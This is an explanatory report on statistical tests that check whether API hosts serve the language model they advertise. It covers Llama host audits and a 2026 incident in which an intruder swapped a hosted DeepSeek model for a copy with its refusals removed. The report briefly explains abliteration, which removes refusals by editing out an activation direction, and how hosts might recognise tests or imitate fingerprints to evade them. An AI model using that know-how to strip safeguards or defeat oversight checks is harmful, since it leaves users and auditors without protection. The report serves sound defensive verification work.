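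A pass also goes out of date when a host changes its software. Repeating the tests helps, but averaging the results delays detection. OpenRouter averages benchmark scores over 32 days. If an endpoint's true score dropped overnight from 70% to 50%, and the threshold for demotion were 60%, the average would take 16 days to fall to the threshold with evenly spaced tests. OpenRouter's live error rate should reveal a tool-calling fault much sooner, but weaker reasoning might go unnoticed for the full 16 days.

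Finally, Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, because it sells access to the same models. The newsletter that presented its 2025 results also promoted the official API, citing a test by Andon Labs as independent confirmation that the API was much better at tool calling. This doesn't make the results wrong. Moonshot gave Fireworks, a direct competitor, a perfect score for schema accuracy, and it published the code and many of the prompts, so a host that disputes its score can rerun the test in public. Moonshot also benefits when its models work well on other hosts. OpenRouter, which calls itself neutral, has long-term partnerships with the hosts it ranks and at first withheld its full data to give them time to improve.

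Moonshot AI gained more power over hosts in July 2026 through its licence for Kimi K3, which requires a hosting business to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every cloud host will need a deal. The clause does not mention verification, but Moonshot could still make passing its verification suite a condition of the agreement. That would give hosts a much stronger reason to fix their faults, though it would also let Moonshot, their competitor, decide who may sell the model.

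## Can samples of text show that a different model is being served?

Passing a developer's verification suite shows that an endpoint can do certain tasks about as well as the reference, but the endpoint may still run a quantized copy or an older release that scores the same. A two-sample test is a more direct check. It compares the endpoint's replies with those of a reference deployment to test whether both could have come from the same distribution. It needs no answer key, so it works on any kind of prompt, including a customer's own requests.

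The test starts from the null hypothesis that both sources give each possible reply with the same probability. The checker measures how far apart the two samples are, then works out how often two samples from the same model would be at least that far apart. If this frequency, called the p-value, falls below a limit set in advance, usually 5% or 1%, the checker rejects the null hypothesis and flags the endpoint. The limit is also the test's false positive rate if its assumptions hold.

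The main difficulty is the number of possible replies. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so the number of possible 50-token replies has more than 250 digits. Two samples from the same model may not have a single reply in common, in which case counting identical replies can't show whether the model was swapped. The checker therefore needs a way to score partial similarity.

### Counting matching tokens

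Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted a general statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a function *k* that gives any two replies a similarity score. If *P* is the reference's distribution and *Q* the endpoint's, then for each prompt

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

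The formula adds the average similarity between two reference replies to the average similarity between two endpoint replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference reply and an endpoint reply. If both sources are the same model, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. If replies are more similar to others from their own source than to those from the other source, the result is positive.

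The kernel that worked best simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here *L* is the maximum length, and a special token pads the end of shorter replies to reach it. The test compares only replies to the same prompt and averages over the prompts.

This kernel misses some differences between models. Suppose the reference replies "red car" half the time and "blue sky" half the time, while the endpoint replies "red sky" half the time and "blue car" half the time. They never give the same reply, but each word is as common at each position in the endpoint's replies as in the reference's, so the MMD is 0. Kernels that compare every substring, or whole replies, can detect such differences, but Gao and colleagues found that these kernels needed far more samples to detect most of the changes hosts are likely to make.

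### A case small enough to do by hand

As an example, each source gives two replies to a single prompt. The reference gives "a b c" and "a b d", and the endpoint gives "a e f" twice. The two reference replies match at two positions, so their similarity is 2. The endpoint's replies match at all three, so their similarity is 3. Each reference reply matches each endpoint reply only at the first position, so the average similarity across sources is 1. The statistic is the sum of the two within-source similarities minus twice the cross-source average, which is 2 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 3.

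The checker can use a permutation test to find out whether 3 is surprisingly large. If both sources were the same model, each reply would be equally likely to have come from either, so the checker shuffles the four replies into new pairs and recomputes the statistic each time. Four replies can be divided into two pairs in only three ways.

| One pair | Other pair | Similarity within the pairs | Twice the average across pairs | Statistic |
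|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c, a b d | a e f, a e f | 2 + 3 | 2 | 3 |
| a b c, a e f | a b d, a e f | 1 + 1 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| a b c, the other a e f | a b d, a e f | 1 + 1 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The real division gives the largest value of the three. If the two sources were identical, each division would be equally likely to do so, so the p-value is 1/3. No set of four replies could give a smaller p-value, however different the sources were. The smallest possible p-value is 1/10 with three replies from each source and 1/35 with four. A checker using a single prompt and a 5% limit therefore needs at least four replies from each source to get a significant result, and many more to detect a subtle change.

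### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models they had altered. They took five instruction-tuned models and either reduced their precision from 32 bits to 16, 8 or 4, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output. The models continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each at temperature 1. With an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level.

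The results behind that median vary widely. The test always detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B, but it detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance. It was also weak at detecting 16-bit copies of 32-bit models, but this matters less in practice because most people regard the 16-bit weights as the real model.

Larger changes were easier to detect. The test nearly always detected the replacement of one model with another, although its power fell to about 75% for close relatives such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the tuning used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. It easily detected a wrong temperature too, which helps find faults but means that a rejection may not indicate a different model.

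Several simpler methods failed when Cai and colleagues tried them on quantized models. They trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. When asked what it was, a model gave at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could usually change even that. Comparing replies at temperature 0 would have flagged every host as serving a different model, because across 100 prompts no service's output ever matched the local copy's exactly.

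### The audit of Llama hosts in 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models. Because a host might reasonably use 16-bit weights, a test rejected an endpoint only if its replies differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference. The researchers set the limit at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and counted an endpoint as failing if at least five of the ten tests rejected it. Each test cost less than a dollar.

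Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed the test. Amazon and Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. Measured by MMD, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

That distance does not show that Perplexity had replaced the model. In one published example, the prompt broke off in the middle of a book's title, and all three of Perplexity's continuations named the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's varied. A lower temperature, or a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens, would make the continuations less varied even with the right weights. The researchers had asked for temperature 1, so the endpoint may have ignored the setting.

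The standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date into the prompt, but the hosts' reported token counts showed that they were leaving it out. The researchers therefore also had to switch their own copy to the older Llama 3 template. Otherwise, they would have been comparing replies to different prompts and might have accused honest hosts of serving a different model.

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication.

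The audit's results are good evidence that undisclosed differences were common among Llama hosts in mid-2024, but they don't show how these companies serve models today. The models tested are now several generations old, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, closed its public endpoints during data collection.

### One reply per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times looks odd to a host that monitors its traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they resemble ordinary use.

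For every prompt, the checker collects one reply from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each position in a reply, the local copy ranks every possible token from most to least probable, and the checker records the rank of the actual token. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a reply made of the tokens the model ranks highest scores close to 0. For example, a four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27.

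Next, the checker finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73. If the host is honest, the endpoint's score comes from the same distribution as the reference scores, so over many prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many positions near 1 would mean that the endpoint often picks tokens to which the reference assigns low probability. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

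Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, with 100 requests to the endpoint for each test. They varied the share of requests answered by a substitute model from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score almost 1, and one that flags 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit substitute, rank test | 4-bit substitute, MMD | 8-bit substitute, rank test | 8-bit substitute, MMD |
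|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test was better on all three 4-bit copies, but only slightly for Llama. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. Both easily detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on those cases.

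A trivial difference in text can distort the MMD test's results. In a trial on commercial endpoints, the MMD test rejected Hugging Face's copy of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. The MMD test compared characters, because APIs often return text without dividing it into tokens, and the missing space moved every later character one place to the left. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

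### Fingerprints from random choices

When language models are asked to choose at random, each has its own biases, so the frequencies of its one-word answers can serve as a fingerprint. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o divided its answers mostly among 42, 37 and 57.

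Bruckner collected fingerprints for 165 models on OpenRouter, using ten tasks in four languages. The tasks included naming a random letter, a favourite colour and a city. Most models answered each task 30 times in each language. The collection took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. The study compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two fingerprints have identical answer frequencies and 1 when they have no answers in common.

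With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%. When its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for checking a host. Each genuine pair was two halves of the same model's answers, which came from the same mix of hosts, whereas a real checker compares one company's endpoint with a reference that runs somewhere else. When Bruckner made that kind of comparison, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than an impostor pair fell from 97% to 88%.

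The same data included 34 cases in which two companies served the same model. In ten of them, the two copies' fingerprints were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The paper says these copies differed more than two distinct models typically do, but this is too strong, because a typical pair is further apart than the closest 5%. Still, a few gaps were very large. Cloudflare's and Parasail's copies of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.72 apart, while the median for different models was 0.46. Bruckner doesn't accuse any host of fraud and mentions updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations.

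The method needs a direct answer, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, which include many of the strongest current models.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses random choices to address the harder case where a host may answer only some requests with a cheaper model, and the checker wants to know how many. Its method, IRIS, asks for short random strings of digits or coin tosses. Before testing a suspect endpoint, the checker collects strings from a trusted reference and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The classifier then labels a string a "tell" if it would be unusual for the reference.

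If a fraction ε of the requests go to the substitute, the expected share of tells is a mixture of the two models' rates, so the checker can work backwards:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{\hat f-\alpha_1}{q-\alpha_1}$$

Here *f̂* is the share of the endpoint's strings that are tells, α₁ is the share for the reference and *q* is the share for the substitute. Suppose 2% of the reference's strings are tells and 62% of the substitute's are. If 16 of 80 strings from the endpoint (20%) are tells, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.62 − 0.02) = 0.30, meaning that about 30% of the requests went to the substitute.

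Zhang and colleagues tried this with 17 models on OpenRouter, mixing real replies to imitate a host that substitutes another model 30% of the time. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, wrongly flagged endpoints with no substitution 1.7% of the time, and estimated the share of substituted replies to within about 4 percentage points. The 85% average covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard to tell apart, either because the two models were close relatives or because the claimed model's strings were not distinctive enough. If IRIS missed every substitution in those pairs, its average detection rate across all 272 would be 68%. A host would also most likely substitute a close relative, since customers are less likely to notice.

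The number of requests needed to detect a substitute model depends on how distinctive its output is. Halving the share of substituted requests roughly doubles that number if the substitute's strings almost never occur in the reference model's output, and quadruples it if the two models' strings overlap heavily.

IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level GPU code. If they are right, a sensitive test can tell almost any two hosts apart, so detecting a difference alone gives a customer little reason to leave.

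### Does a different distribution mean worse answers?

Wu and colleagues looked for a link between such differences and performance. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash through DeepSeek's own API and six other hosts, and measured two kinds of deviation.

For the average deviation, they sent each of 12 prompts to each endpoint 50 times. Every prompt asked the model to choose one of a few digits, sometimes with stated odds. DeepSeek's API reports the probability of each token, so they could compare the endpoint's frequencies θ with the reference probabilities π using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

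$$D_{\text{KL}}(\theta\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_i \theta_i\ln\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is 0 if the endpoint matches the reference. If the reference chose each of two digits half the time and the endpoint chose them 74% and 26% of the time, it would be about 0.12. Small samples give a positive value even for an honest host, so the researchers subtracted the amount expected from chance.

An average can hide occasional bad periods, for example when a busy host sends some requests to a faulty machine. The measure of extreme deviation therefore uses long replies. Each endpoint wrote 20 sequences of 500 tokens, and the reference worked out how surprising it found each token, −ln *p*, compared with the surprise it expected at that point, the entropy *H*:

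$$D=\left|\frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{500}\bigl(-\ln p(y_t)-H_t\bigr)\right|$$

For an honest host, the differences should nearly cancel out over a long reply. The researchers then looked at the worst of the 20 runs as well as the typical one. They also tested each endpoint on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer.

| Endpoint | Average deviation | Largest deviation in 20 runs | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
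|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.035 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 0.029 | 50.6% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.16 | 0.029 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 0.020 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 0.050 | 58.4% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 0.035 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 0.060 | 37.1% |

All six third-party hosts failed the test for average deviation, but this deviation had almost no relation to the endpoints' benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, and the differences were within the margin of error. On Terminal-Bench, Aliyun had by far the largest average deviation but scored within three tasks of DeepSeek's own API.

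Wu and colleagues suggest that extreme deviation matters more for long tasks, because a model that takes many steps has more chances to encounter it. DigitalOcean had the largest extreme deviation and the lowest Terminal-Bench score. It passed 83% of the tasks that needed the fewest requests and 14% of those that needed the most. On the same two groups, the pass rate for the five endpoints the researchers used fell from 77% to 28%, though the natural comparison would be five other hosts and DeepSeek's API.

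The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. StreamLake had the second-largest extreme deviation but one of the best Terminal-Bench scores, while Baidu had the smallest extreme deviation and the second-lowest score. Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which a slow server could cause even when running the right model. The researchers also ran the benchmark and the text test at different times, and they say they have not established the cause.

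### Honest hosts with different settings

Most of these tests treat one set of settings as correct. Hosts choose their own temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and often don't document them. A host may even override the settings a customer requests. A test that compares the host's outputs with a single reference can therefore reject a host that is serving the right weights.

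*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a null hypothesis that covers 16 to 19 reasonable configurations of the claimed model, and its test accepts an endpoint if the replies fit any of them. The test looks for a substitute that answers only a small share of the requests. To distinguish this from a change of settings, it relies on the fact that new settings shift all the replies a little, while occasional substitution makes a few replies very unusual and leaves the rest unchanged.

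The checker sends 200 prompts once each and has a local copy of the claimed model score the replies. As in the measure of extreme deviation, the score compares the surprise of each token with the expected surprise, but this time separately for every reply and in units of its standard deviation:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s* is the surprise of the actual token, and σ² is the variance of the surprise at that position. The checker then finds the single temperature at which the batch's scores center on 0, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings, and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest hosts under every configuration, found the count that each would exceed no more than 5% of the time, and took the highest.

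For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7, so the test flags the endpoint only if at least eight of the 200 replies look unusual. If a host sends 10% of requests to the other model, about 20 of the replies come from that model.

The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve what they advertised, based on their documentation and a short check that they applied the temperature setting. None had a false positive rate above 6.9%. When 10% of requests were substituted, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length. It always detected DeepSeek's model in place of Qwen3.8-27B. The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, was much harder to detect. On short replies, the test detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served it. On long replies, the test detected one company's copy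 69% of the time and never detected the copy from Qwen's own developer.

Under the same wide null hypothesis, both the MMD test and the rank test had zero power against 10% substitution. A change of temperature affects every reply, so a limit loose enough to allow it also allows a small number of replies from another model. Even with the original, narrow null hypothesis, the MMD test has trouble with partial substitution. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of replies from an 8-bit copy into those of the original, its power fell to about 5%, the rate at which it flags honest hosts. (The comparison by Mei and colleagues comes from the developers of the winning test and uses adapted versions of the others, so the exact zeros may not carry over to other set-ups.)

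Which hosts pass depends largely on the configurations the test permits. Qwen's developer appears to apply a penalty of about 1.5 for reusing words. When the researchers left such penalties out of the permitted list, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. The list included several low-precision copies of the model, so the test passed hosts with 4-bit weights when replies were short. A list this broad is sensible for finding a different model, but a customer who has paid for 16-bit weights would need a narrower one.

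### What the checker has to trust

Every test here depends on the reference being the claimed model. If the reference has the wrong template, as nearly happened in the Llama audit, or runs faulty software, an endpoint serving the claimed model will fail the test. The tests differ in the kind of reference they require and the number of requests they send.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | What the checker needs |
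|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | 200 to 250 per test | Replies from a trusted copy |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 | The weights, and 10,000 local replies |
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | About 120 to 240 | Answers from a trusted endpoint |
| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | 80 in the main trial | Strings from a trusted endpoint and likely substitutes |
| Average and extreme deviation (Wu and colleagues) | 600 one-token replies and 20 long ones | A trusted API that reports probabilities |
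| Unusual replies (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | The weights |

Few customers can run a large open-weight model themselves, so most will probably use the developer's API as the reference. They then have to trust the developer to serve the released files. This problem is worse when testing companies that resell closed models, because nobody outside the developer has the weights. Without any reference, a checker can still compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not a substitution the host made from the start.

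### Hosts that recognise the test

All the power figures hold only if the host treats the checker like any other customer. A dishonest host could use the real model only for requests it recognises as tests, as it could with the developers' suites. Wu and colleagues point out that this defeats any fixed, public set of questions, and that keeping the questions secret only delays the problem.

Hosts can recognise some tests more easily than others. Requests for random digits stand out, as does the same Wikipedia extract sent ten times in a row. Bruckner argues that a checker can keep rewording the questions, but did not test whether a fingerprint still works after rewording. The main advantage of the rank test and the test by Mei and colleagues is that they use ordinary prompts sent once each, which are much less conspicuous. Both could also use replies that a customer has already received in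 normal work, provided the customer kept the prompts and settings. The host would then have no separate test to recognise, although it could still treat some customers better than others.

A host might still evade a test that uses ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tried their test against a host that knows exactly how it works, and such a host might send only the most revealing requests to the real model. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report that researchers have trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers to a fingerprinting test. Bruckner's argument that a host could imitate a fingerprint only by more or less running the real model is therefore too optimistic for fingerprints with a limited set of questions. Ruling out such evasion takes checks that need the host's cooperation.

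### How to read a result

A rejection is evidence only that a faithful copy of the reference would rarely give replies this different on these prompts, during this period and with these settings. It does not identify the cause, which could be other weights, lower precision, a wrong template, an ignored temperature setting or, as with Mistral, a missing space. It also does not show that the answers are worse or that the host meant to deceive anyone.

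A rejection is also more likely to be a false alarm when substitution is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model, and a test has 77% power and a 5% false positive rate. It will flag about eight of the ten, along with four or five of the 90 that serve the right model, so more than a third of the flagged endpoints will be false alarms. Repeating the test on new replies removes most of the chance errors, but an error in the reference will recur every time. A sensible next step is to check the template, the temperature and the format of the text, and then test again against a second reference.

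A pass means that the test found no statistically significant difference. It doesn't prove that the distributions are equal, and it is even weaker evidence that the files are the same. The strength of the evidence depends on the test's power to detect the change the customer is worried about. The MMD test had 8% power against an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, so a pass there is almost no evidence that the host uses full precision. The same pass is strong evidence that the host has not swapped in a model from an unrelated family.

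Repeated tests can make up for low power if the host's behaviour stays the same. A test with 33% power misses a dishonest host two times out of three, but three independent tests would catch it at least once about 70% of the time. If each test had a 5% false positive rate, the three would also flag an honest host about 14% of the time. The checker would therefore have to set a stricter limit for each test or combine the samples into one larger test. With the test by Mei and colleagues, doubling the sample from 200 to 400 raised the power against one copy of the previous Qwen release from 33% to 62%, but the power against the copy on Qwen's own platform, with long replies, stayed at zero.

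## Would these checks notice a loss of safety behaviour?

Prime Intellect hosts open-weight models and sells access to them. In November 2026 an intruder replaced one of these models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with an altered copy that almost never refused a request. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the endpoint served the altered copy from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours.

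Somebody had already posted an "abliterated" version of the original model, so the intruder did not have to build the substitute. DeepSeek had published the original under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). Abliteration exploits the finding that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Someone finds this direction by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. In July 2026 the Hugging Face Hub held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

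The intruder left the chat template, the tokenizer and the serving settings unchanged. Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights and found no effect on the science test GPQA Diamond or on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. It also tested the original and the altered copy on three sets of harmful requests. The original refused 98 of 100 requests on JailbreakBench, 304 of 313 on StrongREJECT and 198 of 240 on HarmBench. The altered copy refused one request on JailbreakBench, two on StrongREJECT and none on HarmBench.

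News of the swap came through OpenRouter, which had been sending customers to the endpoint. In an email to those affected, OpenRouter blamed "an attacker with administrative access" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*). Prime Intellect took the cluster out of service on 13 November and published its notice on 19 November. It has not disclosed how the attacker got in or how many requests the altered copy answered. Prime Intellect keeps no request logs, so customers who relied on the model's refusals have to search their own records for replies from the 53 hours of the swap.

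### Which checks would have raised an alarm?

A capability suite would almost certainly have missed the swap. OpenRouter's ranking of hosts uses GPQA Diamond, an airline simulation much like τ-bench, and the rate of tool-call errors. Prime Intellect found no change on GPQA Diamond, and probably none on anything resembling the airline simulation. Tool-call errors depend heavily on the template and parser, which the intruder had not changed. The Endpoint Accuracy Index and Kimi Vendor Verifier also measure only capability, so there is no reason to expect a different result from them.

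Nobody has reported running a distribution test on the endpoint during those two days, so we can only infer the likely result. Abliteration changes the weights, which shifts the model's output probabilities slightly even on harmless prompts. If the shift was about as small as the one 8-bit quantization causes, the MMD test and the rank test would probably have missed it. If it was closer to the shift from light fine-tuning, the MMD test would have had a better than even chance of detecting it. Unchanged benchmark scores are consistent with a shift of either size.

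The replies would have differed far more on prompts that the original model refuses, but ordinary traffic contains few of these. The test by Mei and colleagues, for example, flagged an endpoint when at least eight of 200 short replies looked unusual. Even if every answer to a harmful request counted as unusual, about 4% of the prompts would have to be harmful to reach that threshold. The required share could be higher, because refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, according to research cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. After a compliant opening, the rest of the answer might be likely under the original model, so the test might not count the reply as unusual. A checker can avoid the problem by adding harmful prompts to the sample.

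Hashing the weights on the server would have detected the swap, provided the check covered the files the machine actually loaded. The host also needs to know which version to expect. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists two official sets of weights, one from the launch in September and one from an update on 17 October, and comparing one with the hash of the other would give a false alarm.

An attacker with administrative access might also switch off the check, or leave the original files in place and send requests to a model elsewhere. Prime Intellect says its attacker ran a proxy, a program that relays requests, but does not explain its purpose. If the proxy sent traffic to a separate copy, a hash of the original files would still have matched. Customers can't hash files on somebody else's server, so they would need evidence from the hardware of which model it had loaded.

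Hosts may also be slow to notice an intruder. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing unique links and working credentials. If anyone used a link or credential, Dragos would know that someone had read the prompt. It found attackers stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The attackers stole prompts and are not known to have changed any models.

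The remaining check is to send harmful requests and count refusals. It would have exposed the swap within minutes if anyone had run it during the 53 hours. A weekly test at a random hour would have had about a 32% chance of falling within that period, while a daily test would have run at least twice.

### Refusals as an identity check

Suppose the original model refuses 98% of a set of prompts, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did on JailbreakBench. The probability that it answers five prompts chosen at random is

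$$0.02^5 = 3.2\times 10^{-9}$$

or about 3 in a billion. The altered copy, which refused one prompt in a hundred, would answer all five about 95% of the time. Five answers in a row would therefore be overwhelming evidence that something had changed.

The choice of prompts matters a lot. On HarmBench the original refused only 82.5% of requests, so it would answer five in a row about once in 6,000 tries. Five answers in a row would still be strong evidence in a single test, but a company running the test hourly would get a false alarm roughly every eight months. The calculation also assumes that the five results are independent. Five rewordings of one request would not be independent, because a model that answers the first will probably answer the others.

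*The Instability of Safety* gives some guidance on choosing prompts. In its tests, four models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times at various temperatures. About a quarter of the requests got different decisions on different attempts. Decisions were least consistent by far for requests for copyrighted text and most consistent for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 of the latter. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the model's usual decision 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A checker should therefore try the prompts many times on a reference deployment with the endpoint's settings, and keep those that the deployment consistently refuses.

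Larger samples are necessary if only some requests reach the altered copy. This could have happened at Prime Intellect, which describes the intruder as replacing "a deployment" behind the endpoint, and an endpoint can have several. Zhu and colleagues describe an endpoint that mixes two models with the formula

$$P_{\text{endpoint}}=(1-q)\,P_{\text{original}}+q\,P_{\text{altered}}$$

where *q* is the share of requests that go to the altered model. If *q* is a tenth, the endpoint will answer 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 99% = 11.7% of the harmful prompts. Five prompts are now far too few. There is a 59% chance that none of them reaches the altered copy, and a single answer means little, because the original would answer at least one in five about 10% of the time.

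The next table shows roughly how many prompts a checker needs for a false positive rate of at most 1% and a power of at least 90%. It uses the binomial distribution and assumes, as before, that the original answers 2% of the prompts and the altered copy 99%.

| Requests reaching the altered copy | Prompts the endpoint should answer | Prompts to send | Flag the endpoint if it answers at least |
|---|---|---|---|
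| 100% | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 80 | 6 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 230 | 11 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3,500 | 91 |

The numbers grow so quickly because the altered copy's answers become hard to distinguish from the few that the original gives anyway. Using prompts that the original rarely answers helps more than sending more prompts. If the original answered only once in a thousand times, about 620 prompts would be enough for the last row, though the checker would need several thousand replies from the reference to establish so low a rate.

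Zhu and colleagues also allow *q* to depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. No sample size then guarantees detection, because an attacker, like a dishonest host, could recognise the test prompts. Routing can also skew the results unintentionally. If the host keeps each customer on one machine, one customer in ten will see a model that never refuses, while the other nine will see nothing wrong.

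A normal refusal rate doesn't identify the model either, because a smaller model with similar safety training could pass, so this test is a poor substitute for the distribution tests. It also can detect a loss of safety behaviour only on tasks that the original model refuses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when asked to build working exploits in ten practical tasks. An abliterated copy wouldn't refuse those ten tasks either, so its refusal rate on them would match the original's.

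### Quantization without an intruder

Hosts can also weaken refusals by accident, and the effect is usually smaller. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct after AWQ quantization, sampling at a high temperature, which weakens refusals by itself. The share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 29.8% at full precision to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits, while its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, barely changed. A fair estimate of the damage from 4-bit quantization is therefore about 13 points. Using the 0.3% baseline in the paper's main tables would give 42 points, but that baseline comes from ordinary sampling.

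Some of the other methods in the paper did more harm, but they also trained the model on a few example replies. One of these methods, AQLM, produced a 4-bit Llama that answered 18.5% of harmful requests after training on ten harmless examples, and 77.4% after training on examples of compliance with harmful requests. The 8-bit figures were almost as high, at 17.1% and 75.3%, so the extra training probably caused most of the damage.

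The number of bits is a poor guide to changes in refusal rate in other studies too. Kadadekar, whose AWQ and GPTQ copies lost many of their refusals, also tested llama.cpp's formats. The next table gives the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, among the models in each format.

| Format | Approximate bits | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
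| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

Three of these formats use about 4 bits, but the largest change is 2.7 points in one and more than 50 in the other two. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covers 24 settings and four benchmarks, and it also found that the effects depended on the model.

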